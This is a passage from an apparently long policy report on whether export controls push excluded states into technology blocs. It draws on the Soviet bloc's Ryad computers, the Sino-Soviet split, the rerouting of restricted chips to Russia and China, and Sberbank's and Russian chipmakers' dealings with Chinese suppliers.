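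Those records also show how the embargo affected the choice. In February 1968 Soviet officials told a Polish delegation that IBM had refused to license its new machines to any socialist country. A British firm would sell them a computer but not the technical documents. By July the British government had agreed to discuss selling the documents, but the French, the other possible partner, could not supply production and test equipment because of the embargo. The British later offered a medium-sized machine but not the large one that the Soviet Union also wanted. Copying IBM required nobody's permission, and Soviet officials told the Poles that it was legal because IBM had not registered the relevant patent in their countries.

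The allies disagreed about which design to use and whom to work with. East Germany and Bulgaria favoured IBM's design, although East Germany wanted to work only with the Soviet Union rather than the whole group. Czechoslovakia and Poland preferred the British design. Poland's main computer factory had signed a licence agreement with a British firm in 1967 and did not want to start again. Poland joined reluctantly in autumn 1969.

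### Who made what

The partners divided the range between them. The table shows how far each had got by 1975. It draws mostly on *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), a declassified CIA report whose production figures are estimates based on factory visits, émigrés and published sources.

| Country | Main task | Origin of the design | Progress by 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | ES-1020 and ES-1030, plus the largest models | IBM, adapted to Soviet parts | About 1,370 of the two smaller models; the largest still in development |
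| East Germany | ES-1040 | IBM, copied closely | About 100 a year |
| Hungary | ES-1010, the smallest model | French licence | Output had reached only 100 |
| Czechoslovakia | ES-1021 | Only partly IBM-compatible | Fewer than two a month |
| Poland | ES-1030 | IBM | One prototype |
| Bulgaria | ES-1020 and disc drives | IBM for the computer | Small-capacity drives in production |
| Romania | Minor | – | Joined in 1973 |

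Two shared standards made the computers in the range compatible. One was the instruction set, the list of basic operations a processor can carry out. Factories in Minsk and East Germany could use quite different circuits, as long as every instruction gave the same result on both machines. The other was the connection between the processor and equipment such as printers and disc drives, which let a Bulgarian drive work with an East German computer. Hungary's machine couldn't run the others' programs and belonged to the range only because it could use the same equipment.

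Even the closer copies varied in their compatibility with IBM software. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) reports that an East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020. Copying the software took about as long as IBM had taken to write it. Its commands stayed in English, so some Soviet operators needed a dictionary.

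### How far behind the machines were

Production began in late 1972, almost three years late and nearly ten years after comparable production in the West. A Soviet planning official had hinted in 1971 that 12,000 to 15,000 machines would be available by the end of 1975, but the partners built about 1,700. By Cappiello's figures, IBM was installing more than 1,200 System/360 computers a month in 1967, a rate that would match the bloc's five-year output in about six weeks.

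The machines also fell short of their specifications. They had roughly a quarter of the planned memory and, depending on the model, ran 15 to 50 percent below their target speeds. The shortage of good chips was a large part of the problem. Soviet factories made few usable ones before 1974, and the military had first pick.

In 1977 the CIA put Soviet computing about ten years behind the West. In 1980 it estimated that the lag for general-purpose computers had been about seven years in the mid-1970s, and expected it to grow. It forecast that by the late 1980s the bloc would be using the equivalent of Western machines from the early 1970s. Because the partners had adopted IBM's design, they had to follow IBM's changes to keep their software compatible, and they could start only after IBM had made them. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978) nevertheless described the project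 as technologically, politically and economically important. That seems fair, since the partners did get a common line of machines into production, which is more than most joint projects between excluded states have achieved.

### What came from the West

The Ryad computer project depended heavily on Western goods and knowledge. The Soviet Union secretly acquired IBM computers in the mid-to-late 1960s, and East Germany obtained one too. East German engineers took theirs apart and measured it, then needed at least 7,000 person-years to produce a prototype of their own. Leese (2023) overstates this dependence by writing that the Soviets bought and stole computer technology instead of creating it. No Ryad model exactly matched an IBM one, and Soviet engineers had to write their own microprograms, the low-level code that carries out each instruction.

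According to the 1980 CIA report, IBM's documents helped the Soviet Union more than IBM's hardware did, and many of them were openly available. The Soviet Union also owned some IBM computers legally, so it could take part in SHARE, the users' group in which IBM's customers exchanged programs.

The partners also needed Western parts and machinery. The Soviet Union could not, or would not, supply its allies with enough chips, so Hungary built its computer largely from Western components, and East Germany mixed American, West German and Japanese parts with communist ones. Bulgaria bought large numbers of Western magnetic heads for its disc drives, some of them illegally. The Soviet Union bought whole plants for making circuit boards. The joint project might have produced much less under a complete embargo.

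Smuggling was also inefficient. Galeev and Sastry describe Soviet ministries, factories and even the Olympic Committee competing for the same IBM computer, sometimes through different intelligence agencies. Agreeing on who should get a scarce machine would presumably be even harder for several states than for organisations within one.

### Why Bulgaria joined eagerly and Romania didn't

Bulgaria was over 80 percent rural in 1945, but by the mid-1980s it had more than 45 percent of the electronics export trade within the Eastern bloc, according to Christian and Petrov (2025), in *Assisting an Automatic Dream*. Its planners saw in the mid-1960s that none of their allies mass-produced computers yet. They bought a production licence from Fujitsu of Japan, used state spies to acquire technology, and then secured the right to specialise in processors and memory devices within Comecon, the Soviet-led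 economic organisation. Memory devices brought in most of the profit.

Petrov's *A Cyber-Socialism at Home and Abroad* attributes this success to Bulgaria's political loyalty, which its leaders used to win large protected markets. A customer in Moscow had little chance of buying an IBM disc drive instead of a Bulgarian one. The embargo therefore helped Bulgaria's exporters by keeping out better competitors, while Comecon assigned them the business.

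The United Nations also helped Bulgaria. Its industrial development agency sent experts from West Germany, Denmark, the United States and Yugoslavia to work at an instrument design institute in Sofia from March to August 1968. Christian and Petrov count 33 of the agency's projects in Bulgaria by the start of the 1980s, eight of them in computing, automation and electronics.

Romania did not join Ryad until 1973, and its contribution was still minor in 1980. Sikora found that it took no part in a discussion of a joint electronics centre in 1964 and showed little interest in Ryad in 1968, when it was doing no research on computers of that generation. Politics probably mattered too. In 1964 the Romanian party had declared its autonomy within the Soviet alliance, and according to the Wilson Center, this remained the basis of its policy towards Comecon for the rest of the communist period. Romania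 had resisted Comecon's plans for dividing up industry, and when the Soviet Union was slow to equip a large steel plant at Galați, it hired a British and French consortium. It also turned to the West for computers, licensing a French design.

The West rewarded this independence. A Reagan-era memo (Reagan Library, 2025) discusses whether to sell Romania technology to encourage it to act more independently of Moscow. Secretary of State George Shultz strongly favoured the sale. But according to the memo, no safeguards could stop Romania from passing the technology on, and it seemed increasingly willing to do so in return for Soviet favours. This is a serious problem for any wedge strategy that uses technology as the reward, because the state that receives the technology can trade it to the adversary.

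### Did the embargo cause the joint project?

Christian and Petrov present the Western embargo as one reason the Soviet Union created Comecon. CoCom itself fits this account poorly because it dates from November 1949, ten months after Comecon, although the United States had begun restricting exports to the East in 1948. Comecon was two decades old when the Ryad partners signed their agreement, and they had been under the embargo for almost as long without building a common computer, so the embargo alone can't explain why they started when they did.

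Controls were loosening at the time. Cappiello points out that the Soviet resolution of December 1967 came within months of an American decision to allow licences for some simple computer production lines in Eastern Europe. Soviet planners saw a chance to get Western technology through their allies. The economist Kazimierz Poznanski, whom Cappiello quotes, argues that Moscow expected the East Europeans to buy what the Soviet Union was barred from buying. On this account, the embargo encouraged cooperation because CoCom restricted the Soviet Union more than its allies, which made the allies more useful as buyers.

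According to the 1977 CIA report, the Soviet Union also wanted to make Eastern Europe less reliant on Western computers. This motive had little to do with the embargo, since free trade would have given Moscow more reason to worry about that reliance.

Western Europe is a rough comparison, because its firms could buy whatever they liked from IBM. In 1973 Siemens of West Germany, Philips of the Netherlands and CII of France formed Unidata to build a common range of computers that could compete with IBM's. Fear of depending on one American firm was enough to start a joint project, even without an embargo. Unidata lasted only two years, because the French government found CII an American-linked partner instead.

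Poland might have left Ryad in the same way if it had been free to. The allies with good Western licences were generally the reluctant ones, which suggests that exclusion makes a joint project more attractive, or at least that access makes it less so. East Germany fits this argument poorly, since it had close ties to West German manufacturers and was still the most successful partner. The reluctant members stayed mostly because of Soviet power. The commission that ran the project first met in Moscow in September 1968, weeks after Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia.

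Most likely, the alliance made the project possible and Soviet pressure kept the partners in it, while the embargo determined much of its form. Without the embargo, the partners could probably have licensed a good Western design and bought better equipment to build it. They might still have built it jointly, but Poland and Czechoslovakia would have had even less reason to agree.

### The stricter embargo on China

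When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the United States responded by banning all trade with it. America's allies would not go that far, but in 1952 they set up a separate committee, ChinCom, which withheld about 200 more kinds of goods from China than from the Soviet Union. This gap, known as the "China differential", grew in 1954, when CoCom relaxed its controls on the Soviet Union but not those on China.

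The differential was originally meant to punish China, but some American officials soon saw it as a way to make China an expensive ally for the Soviet Union. If China could not buy machinery in the West, it would ask Moscow for it, and Moscow would have to pay for the aid or disappoint its partner. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, made this case to the British and French leaders at Bermuda in December 1953, arguing that keeping China under maximum pressure offered the best hope of straining its relations with the Soviet Union.

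For several years the pressure seemed instead to bring China and the Soviet Union closer together. The Soviet Union became China's main trading partner, accounting for about half its trade in the mid-1950s, and helped it build more than a hundred large industrial plants. Chinese engineers also used Soviet designs to build their country's first electronic computers in 1958 and 1959. Measured by trade and joint production, exclusion and alliance together had produced a good deal of cooperation.

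Shu Guang Zhang's *Economic Cold War* (2001) uses Chinese and American records to argue that the embargo contributed to the later Sino-Soviet split. In Zhang's account, the embargo did limited direct damage to the Chinese economy but left China dependent on Soviet goods and credit. Chinese leaders asked for more than Moscow wanted to give and resented having to repay it. This fits the reasoning behind Dulles's policy. It is harder to establish how much the resentment mattered, because a poor country industrialising quickly would have asked its rich ally for a lot anyway.

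The timing also fits the argument poorly. Britain abandoned the differential in May 1957 and other allies soon followed, so China could buy more from Western Europe and Japan just before its relations with Moscow collapsed. If the burden of supplying China had been the main problem, those relations should have improved. However, the American ban continued until 1971, and grievances can outlast their cause. Easier trade with the rest of the West may also have reduced what China stood to lose by quarrelling with its ally. When the split came, China turned to Canada and Australia for grain and to Japan and Western Europe for machinery.

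Most of the Sino-Soviet quarrel was about things other than the embargo. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, denounced Stalin in 1956 without consulting Mao Zedong, who still used Stalin's reputation to support his own. Khrushchev also wanted peaceful coexistence with the United States, which Mao considered a surrender. In 1958 Mao took a Soviet proposal for a joint submarine fleet as an attempt to control China's coast, and then shelled islands held by Taiwan without properly warning Moscow. The next year the Soviet Union withdrew its promise of a sample atomic bomb and stayed neutral when Chinese and Indian troops clashed. The historian Lorenz Lüthi, in *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008), gives ideology the largest role. None of these disputes depended on the embargo, and together they seem enough to explain the split. The embargo probably made a bad relationship somewhat worse.

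In the summer of 1960 Khrushchev recalled nearly 1,400 Soviet specialists from China within weeks, and many left projects unfinished. Both camps now excluded China, and the West kept stricter controls on it than on the Soviet bloc. When CoCom reviewed its lists in 1968 and 1969, American negotiators tried to confine most of the relaxation to Eastern Europe, according to a memo in Cappiello's thesis. The Soviet Union and China, the two most powerful targets of Western controls, did not cooperate on computers for most of the next three decades, despite strong commercial reasons to do so.

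### Which conditions hold today

As in the Soviet bloc, the hub today is short of a key component, in this case high-bandwidth memory, and its own users want what it can make. The excluding coalition still relies largely on separate governments being willing to enforce its rules. Galeev and Sastry think CoCom had the easier task, because the West was more united then and traded far less with its rival.

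China is a stronger hub than the Soviet Union was. Its technology firms sell around the world, and its AI models are not ten years behind. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese firm Moonshot released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Huawei also has its own software stack, so its partners would have to wait for Huawei to set the standard, whereas Ryad's engineers had to wait for an American firm.

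But China can't compel its partners to take part. It has no troops in Russia or Iran and no equivalent of Comecon, which could assign disc drive production to Bulgaria and provide the customers. If Russia prefers smuggled Nvidia chips to Huawei's, China can offer a better price or accept the refusal. The memory of the Sino-Soviet split may also make China and Russia wary of depending on each other for something important.

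The Soviet Union was the hub of its bloc and faced the tightest Western restrictions of any member. It valued its allies partly because they could buy Western technology that it could not. Today the hub is the least restricted of the excluded states, so the others have little Western technology to offer it.

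## Does the indirect trade in restricted chips tie sanctioned states together?

Restricted Western chips still reach Russia and China, usually through traders who buy them in one country and resell them in another. Russia gets most of its supplies from mainland China and Hong Kong. American firms designed many of these chips, and the traders sell them for profit, so the trade doesn't by itself show that one excluded state is helping another.

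### Who sells, who resells and who buys

Chip designers and server makers sell to distributors around the world. Trading companies buy from the distributors and ship the goods to importers in Russia or China, sometimes through another trading company in a third country. The final buyers range from cloud providers to weapons factories.

Re:Russia (2024), an analysis website, reported figures on this trade from the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics. Between January and October 2023, firms from the excluding coalition made 48.5 percent of the military goods that Russia imported, and Chinese firms made 41.2 percent. The goods took these main routes:

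| Route into Russia | Share of military goods | Share of critical components |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 38.0% | 38.9% |
| Hong Kong | 30.9% | 18.1% |
| Turkey | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Members of Russia's customs union | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Hong Kong's government enforces only UN sanctions, not Western ones. ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, a campaign group critical of that government, calls the city a "systemic hub" for sanctioned goods and payments. The Insider, a Russian news outlet in exile, also found that three shell companies in Hong Kong were the key exporters of Intel, Altera and AMD processors to Russia. Russia imported $13 million worth of these brands' processors in 2024. Manufacturers put Intel and AMD chips into servers that they sold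 as Russian-made.

Turkey belongs to NATO and the UAE is a close American partner, so both fit Early's finding that sanctions busters are often friendly to the United States. India has good relations with both sides. The Institute of International Finance, a banking association, found that India, Turkey and China increased exports to both Central Asia and Russia, according to bne IntelliNews' *Exports from the West to Central Asia boom*.

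The best-documented case involving AI hardware also passed through India. In October 2024 Bloomberg News reported that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. India had imported the servers from Malaysia. Each server can hold eight accelerators, so the shipments may have contained almost 8,900 of them.

Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross the border with few checks. European exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus rose sharply after the invasion of Ukraine. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* concludes that the rise was too large for local demand to explain, but acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial. Southeast Asia is a more important route for chips going to China.

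### How analysts detect rerouted goods

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so analysts rely on its partners' records. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), for example, combines data from 38 countries that accounted for 80 percent of Russia's trade.

A sudden rise in exports to a small country near Russia is one sign of rerouting. Another is a gap between the exporter's records and the importer's. If Germany records $10 million of machinery exports to Kyrgyzstan, but Kyrgyzstan records only $4 million of machinery imports from Germany, the missing $6 million may have stayed in Russia on the way. Delays and clerical errors also cause gaps, but the importer's figure should normally be higher, because importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters don't.

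*The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) used both signs to study exports from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. An earlier version, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), describes the method. The researchers used monthly data for thousands of product categories from January 2017 to December 2023. They compared exports before and after the sanctions, exports to these three countries with exports to the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods with other goods. A general boom in Kazakhstan would have raised its imports of both kinds of goods, so it couldn't explain why imports of sanctioned goods rose more.

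After March 2022, exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose 20 to 45 percent relative to exports of other goods. There was no such difference before the war. New routes appeared within two to four months. About half of the additional exports never appeared in the import records of their stated destinations.

The rerouting made up for less than 10 percent of the sanctions' impact, although for many products it replaced more than half of the lost direct trade. Russia gained more from Chinese and Turkish exporters increasing their own sales. In early 2023 the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods (civilian and military) through Russia, and the missing trade in these goods then declined somewhat.

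The product categories behind these estimates are broader than the sanctions lists, so the researchers count some legal trade as sanctioned. The study also covers goods as varied as pumps and ski suits, and international customs statistics don't separate AI accelerators from other processors.

### What Russia gets and what it pays

The KSE Institute's later *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers a narrower set of goods, 50 types of "common high priority" goods that include chips, other electronics and machine tools that Russia's arms industry needs. The value of Russia's imports of these goods has fallen by more than half, even though its war effort needs more of them. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent.

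Chips don't fit this pattern. Chinese suppliers replaced Western ones almost completely for static converters, which are power-supply devices, but not for processors or for a broad category of other integrated circuits. Hong Kong took over the coalition's sales in both chip categories, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that most of the products are still coalition-made. So for the goods most closely related to AI, Russia seems to have changed its dealers more than its manufacturers.

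They found little sign that the coalition's exporters now send such goods through Russia's customs union on a large scale, except for some products such as network equipment. A think-tank report summarised in The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* found that shipments of some priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia grew in 2025. The two findings are consistent if these shipments grew from a small base.

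By 2025 Chinese sellers were also charging Russia about four times what their other customers paid for the same type of goods, a premium of about 300 percent. This premium doubled in 2023, as Chinese sales grew. Some of it may reflect better products, since a category can include both cheap and expensive items, and Russia already paid more than other customers in 2021. But Russia has almost no alternative to Chinese suppliers for computer-controlled machine tools, and the premium on those was also close to 300 percent. These sellers seem to be charging a captive customer as much as they can, which fits Hirschman's argument about dependence.

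The KSE Institute's data have gaps in places where many resellers operate. Records for the UAE are missing, and those for Hong Kong, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam are incomplete. Risinger and Hilgenstock still estimate that the data cover 97 to 98 percent of Russia's imports of these goods, but this is hard to check without the missing records. They don't claim that export controls caused the price changes.

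### The Russian market for accelerators

The Russian technology portal TAdviser put sales of AI accelerators in Russia at 62.7 billion roubles in 2025, or roughly $750 million. Cards based on Nvidia chips made up about 84 percent of units sold. *Российский рынок ИИ превысил 316 млрд рублей* (ServerNews, 2026) reports a newer estimate from the research agency AIANA, which valued the whole Russian AI market in 2025 at 316.1 billion roubles and put computing hardware at 31.1 percent of that, or about 98 billion roubles. The hardware figure could include servers and other equipment as well as accelerators, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with TAdviser's.

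Nvidia has a smaller share of the market in China than in Russia, even though the controls on Russia are much tighter. It had about 55 percent of China's accelerator market in 2025, and Chinese makers had nearly 41 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). China has its own manufacturers and a government that pushes firms to buy from them, while Russia has the resale trade and engineers who already know CUDA.

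Nobody seems to know exactly how many accelerators Russia has. Russian data centres held about 10,000 graphics processors in early 2025, according to www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025), and industry executives thought the centres would need 70,000 by 2030. If the Indian servers held a full set of chips, that one supplier sent almost as many in five months as Russian data centres had installed. Either the count misses many machines or many of the servers weren't yet in use there.

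This trade now appears to have nearly stopped. The Russian firm Kodik says that imports of GPU servers without the manufacturer's consent, which Russia calls "parallel imports", fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to tens in 2026. Delivery times rose from two months to six, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). This is one company's estimate, but its figure for 2024 is consistent with the Indian shipments.

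Russia's own import restrictions, as well as foreign enforcement, may have caused some of its hardware shortage. CNews' *Закрученные гайки привели к дефициту «железа» и памяти в России* (2026) reported in October that the trade ministry had restricted imports of components, which left data centres short of memory and other equipment. The government was urgently considering exemptions.

### Chips smuggled into China

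China receives far more smuggled AI chips than Russia does. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, presented an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). They think smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Even the lowest figure equals the reported number of graphics processors in all Russian data centres.

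The range is so wide because smugglers don't report their shipments. Grunewald and Fist combined public evidence in a probabilistic model, which turns uncertain guesses about each part of the trade into a range for the total. According to CNAS, they also give general reasons to expect a lot of smuggling: China has a long history of acquiring American technology despite export controls, few smugglers have faced penalties, and American chips are faster, more plentiful and easier to program than those that Chinese firms can buy legally. These reasons make large-scale smuggling likely, but they don't help much in choosing between 50,000 chips and 300,000.

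The organisation's analysts thought in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly limited but would grow, and Epoch AI, a research institute, judges that they were right. Later evidence supports the view that the trade is large. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro with diverting AI servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. The prosecutors alleged that this company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. If the charges are accurate, a single route could have carried tens of thousands of chips, and the bottom of the CNAS range is probably too low.

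These cases involve American sellers, Asian middlemen and Chinese buyers. Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea have no obvious role, since they have few Nvidia chips to pass on. Smuggling chips to China therefore creates business ties with traders in Southeast Asia but hardly any with other excluded states. Russian and Chinese buyers may compete for the same servers.

### When Washington threatened the banks

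Traders also need a bank that will handle the payment. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which let the US Treasury sanction foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia's Military-Industrial Base* describes the order as a broad expansion of American sanctions. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the definition of that base to cover most people and firms already under its Russian sanctions, including Russia's largest banks.

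Within weeks, Chinese banks decided to stop all services to the Russian arms industry, whatever the currency or location, according to Ukrinform's *Chinese banks tighten restrictions on Russia after Biden's sanctions order*. They also began checking non-Russian clients who shipped important goods to Russia through third countries. Some went further than the order required. Newsweek reported that one Chinese bank told a Russian buyer of machine-tool equipment that it would stop all settlements with Russia, regardless of the product or currency.

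China's four largest state banks had already complied with American sanctions on Iran and North Korea to protect their access to dollar clearing, according to RBC-Ukraine's *China banks tighten restrictions on Russia*. Given the earlier example of the supplier and its bank, we would expect them to comply.

The order disrupted trade but didn't stop it. According to Chinese customs data, exports to Russia were about 16 percent lower in March 2024 than a year before, but they grew by around 4 percent over 2024 as a whole. In 2025 they fell by roughly a tenth, partly because car sales dropped after Russia raised its fees on imported vehicles, so the fall is weak evidence about the banks. Small banks that do hardly any business in dollars have less to fear from the Treasury, and Reuters reported in 2024 that some Chinese exporters had turned to small banks near the Russian border.

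Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium after the order. Chinese sellers would probably have charged Russia more if payments had become much riskier. But the nervous sellers may have left, and the rest may already have been charging as much as Russia would pay. Monthly prices for such a mixed set of goods are also noisy enough to hide a modest change.

Chupilkin and colleagues provide some independent evidence that banks matter. Rerouting through Russia's neighbours was significantly less common for products that normally need trade finance, such as bank guarantees of payment. Their data end in December 2023, so the order can't explain this pattern.

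### Does the trade bring these states closer together?

The resale trade does create business connections that China and Russia could use for other purposes. A trader in Hong Kong who has found a Russian customer, a willing bank and a shipping route for Intel processors could use all three to deliver Huawei's accelerators. The two countries have also moved away from the dollar. Yuan settlement rose from 15 percent at the end of 2021 to 27 percent in September 2023, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China Banks Tighten Curbs on Russia After US Sanctions Order*. Each new American threat to the banks gives both governments another reason to build payment channels that the Treasury can't reach.

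Dependence can also turn into a longer relationship. A Russian factory that installs Chinese machine tools will need Chinese parts and technicians for years. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that a similar pattern is emerging across Russian technology. That seems right for machine tools, but the accelerator market had not produced such lasting ties by 2025.

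In that market, the resale trade has probably slowed Russia's adoption of Chinese technology. Every Nvidia server that arrives makes Russian engineers more dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software. Local manufacturers also plan around American chips. In February 2026 the Russian server maker Yadro announced that its machines supported Nvidia's H200 and one of the newer Blackwell cards, according to www1.ru (2026). A company that expected to rely on Huawei would have less reason to add this support.

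The middlemen's interests also differ from those of a bloc. They earn money because the coalition's goods are desirable and hard to get, and they would lose much of that income if the sanctions ended or if Russia switched to chips it could order directly from Huawei. The trade also doesn't require the Chinese government to give up anything for Russia, beyond tolerating businesses that bring in revenue.

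On the evidence up to 2025, I think resold Nvidia chips probably delayed a Chinese–Russian technology bloc more than they advanced it, at least in AI hardware. The collapse in server imports could change this. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026) reports that Russian firms are suffering from "microchip hunger" and comparing Chinese replacements for Nvidia. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, has also been looking for Chinese chips. Stricter enforcement against resellers may therefore push Russia towards China, the supplier the coalition least wants it to have.

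Price could still keep many buyers away. If Russian buyers had to pay four times the usual price, as they do for other sensitive goods from China, Huawei's $37,000 Ascend 950DT would cost them almost $150,000.

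## How far do China and Russia build chips and AI together?

Sberbank, the bank that developed Russia's flagship AI model, GigaChat, probably has the best chance of any Russian organisation of getting Chinese AI chips. On 1 January 2025 Reuters reported that President Putin had told the government and Sberbank to develop AI cooperation with China. A month later a senior Sberbank executive told Reuters that the bank planned joint research with Chinese scientists.

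The table separates projects that someone has only announced from those that have delivered something usable, and lists what each country contributes.

| Project | Stage in early December 2026 | From China | From Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sberbank's research with Chinese scientists | Announced | Researchers | Researchers |
| Chinese accelerators for GigaChat | Announced as a hope | Chips | Money |
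| AI ties agreed by the two heads of government | Announced | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Chinese accelerators tested by the Russian firm T1 | Delivered, at least for testing | Chips | Testing |
| Tramplin's Irtysh processor | On the market | Design | Brand and, according to Tramplin, security features |
| Element's chips for Chinese cars | Reportedly in production | Location and customers | The manufacturer |
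| Russian AI models built on Alibaba's Qwen | Delivered | Published model | Further training |

A signed contract would normally come between announcement and delivery. The Irtysh and Element projects presumably have one, but little is public about the terms. No contract for GigaChat's accelerators is publicly known.

### Has Sberbank received any Chinese chips?

In May 2026, while Putin was visiting Beijing, Sberbank's chief executive German Gref told Russian television that the bank hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat. Gref didn't say which chips, according to Bryanski's Reuters report. *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) names Huawei's Ascend 950 family as the most likely candidate.

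Huawei designed the two chips in that family for different jobs, the 950PR mainly for running finished models and the 950DT for training new ones. It didn't expect to ship the 950DT before the last quarter of 2026. With only the 950PR, Sberbank could offer GigaChat to its customers but would need other hardware to train the next version.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Sberbank had received any Ascend 950 chips. It may own other Chinese accelerators, since Tom's Hardware describes its equipment as a mix of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian products. Ascend 950 chips could also have been delivered without an announcement. Sberbank has been under full American blocking sanctions since April 2022, so a Chinese supplier would have good reason not to publicize a sale.

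Sberbank's main competitors for these chips are Chinese companies. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, but its manufacturer, SMIC, has trouble producing enough working chips, and each one takes an estimated eight months to make. ByteDance, which created TikTok, ordered $5.6 billion worth early in the year, when a card cost about 60,000 yuan ($9,000), according to CNews. If the whole order were spent on cards at that price, it would buy about 620,000, more than four-fifths of Huawei's target. At the September price of 80,000 yuan, it would still buy about 470,000. Alibaba and Tencent are also waiting for large orders.

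But Russia could do a lot with a small share of Huawei's chips. Huawei could match the 10,000 or so graphics processors that Russian data centres held in early 2025 with 1.3 percent of its 2026 target. The queue explains why Sberbank can't buy on ByteDance's scale, but not why it would have to wait for a few thousand cards if the Chinese government wanted it to have them. The apparent lack of even a small delivery is therefore some evidence that Russian AI isn't a priority for Beijing, although a sale could have been kept secret.

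Civilian companies like Sberbank may have more reason than Russia's arms makers to switch to Chinese chips. In Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* (2026), Allen Maggard, an analyst at the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, argues that the arms industry can still afford Western chips for individual weapons, but civilian firms can't afford enough of them to build up computing capacity. A missile needs only a few processors, so a high price for each adds little to its cost, while a data centre needs thousands.

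Sberbank is also trying to develop its own chip. Kommersant's *«Сбер» разработал собственный чип для ИИ-вычислений* (2026) reports that the bank presented a prototype on 28 November that uses light to do some calculations in a neural network. It can perform more than a trillion operations per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed of Nvidia's H100, if the two figures count the same kind of operation. Sberbank's main aim is to use less energy, and one prototype is weak evidence of what a later version could do. The bank also describes the work as a contribution to technological independence, which would presumably include independence from China.

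### A Chinese processor with a Russian name

Tramplin Electronics, a young Russian company, is marketing a processor called Irtysh. According to Tom's Hardware, it uses a design from the Chinese firm Loongson. The published specifications of the 16-core and 32-core versions exactly match those of two Loongson processors, which suggests that the chips are the same or nearly the same. Tramplin says its engineers reworked the design and added their own security and encryption features, but outsiders have not been able to check this.

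Irtysh is a general-purpose processor, not an AI accelerator. Every AI server needs a processor of this kind to run its operating system and send work to the accelerators, but the accelerators do nearly all the heavy calculation. Even if Tramplin replaced every Intel processor in Russia's AI servers with an Irtysh, a shortage of accelerators would still limit Russia's AI.

The project nevertheless has a willing supplier, which the Soviet bloc's Ryad computers lacked. Tramplin was selling a processor little more than a year after its founding. But its engineers have probably learned much less than Ryad's did. East Germany ended up with people who could design a large computer, while Tramplin may have acquired little more than a supply of chips and the right to put its name on them.

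A Russian name on a Chinese chip has some commercial value, because Russian state buyers favour domestic electronics. Official statistics could count the rebranded chip as progress towards self-sufficiency even though it makes Russia more dependent on a Chinese supplier.

Irtysh could also give the two countries a common technical standard, because it uses Loongson's own instruction set. A program that a Russian company adapts for Irtysh should also run on Loongson machines in China with little extra work. But Loongson controls the instruction set, so Tramplin would have to follow any changes Loongson made, much as the Ryad engineers had to follow IBM.

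### Element's production in China

Element, Russia's largest chipmaker, makes about half of the country's microelectronics, mostly for defence and industry. Sberbank bought 41.9 percent of Element in January 2026 for 27 billion roubles ($356 million) and raised its stake to 49.8 percent in the summer. Kommersant reports that the government wants the company through which Sberbank holds this stake to bring Russia's chip factories together.

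Element is far from able to make a chip like the Ascend. Russia's most advanced manufacturing plans are for 65-nanometre chips by 2030, which Tom's Hardware puts about 25 years behind the leading edge. Sberbank's investment may help Russia make more of its own simple chips, but Russia will still need to import accelerators.

The company has reportedly begun making chips in China for the Chinese car market. If so, this is probably the closest the two countries' civilian chip industries come to joint production, because a Russian manufacturer is supplying something Chinese customers want. Neither its output there nor the Russian share of the technology is publicly known.

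Even a large operation would be weak evidence of an AI bloc, because cars mostly use ordinary chips, which the excluding coalition doesn't stop China from buying or making. The arrangement also moves production towards China, the hub. Element gets access to Chinese customers, but any factory, and many of the skills people acquire there, will be in China. Bulgaria's work on Ryad, by contrast, brought it factories at home. Maggard sees a shift towards "greater mutual access" between the two electronics industries that probably favours China.

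### Chinese accelerators and models in Russia

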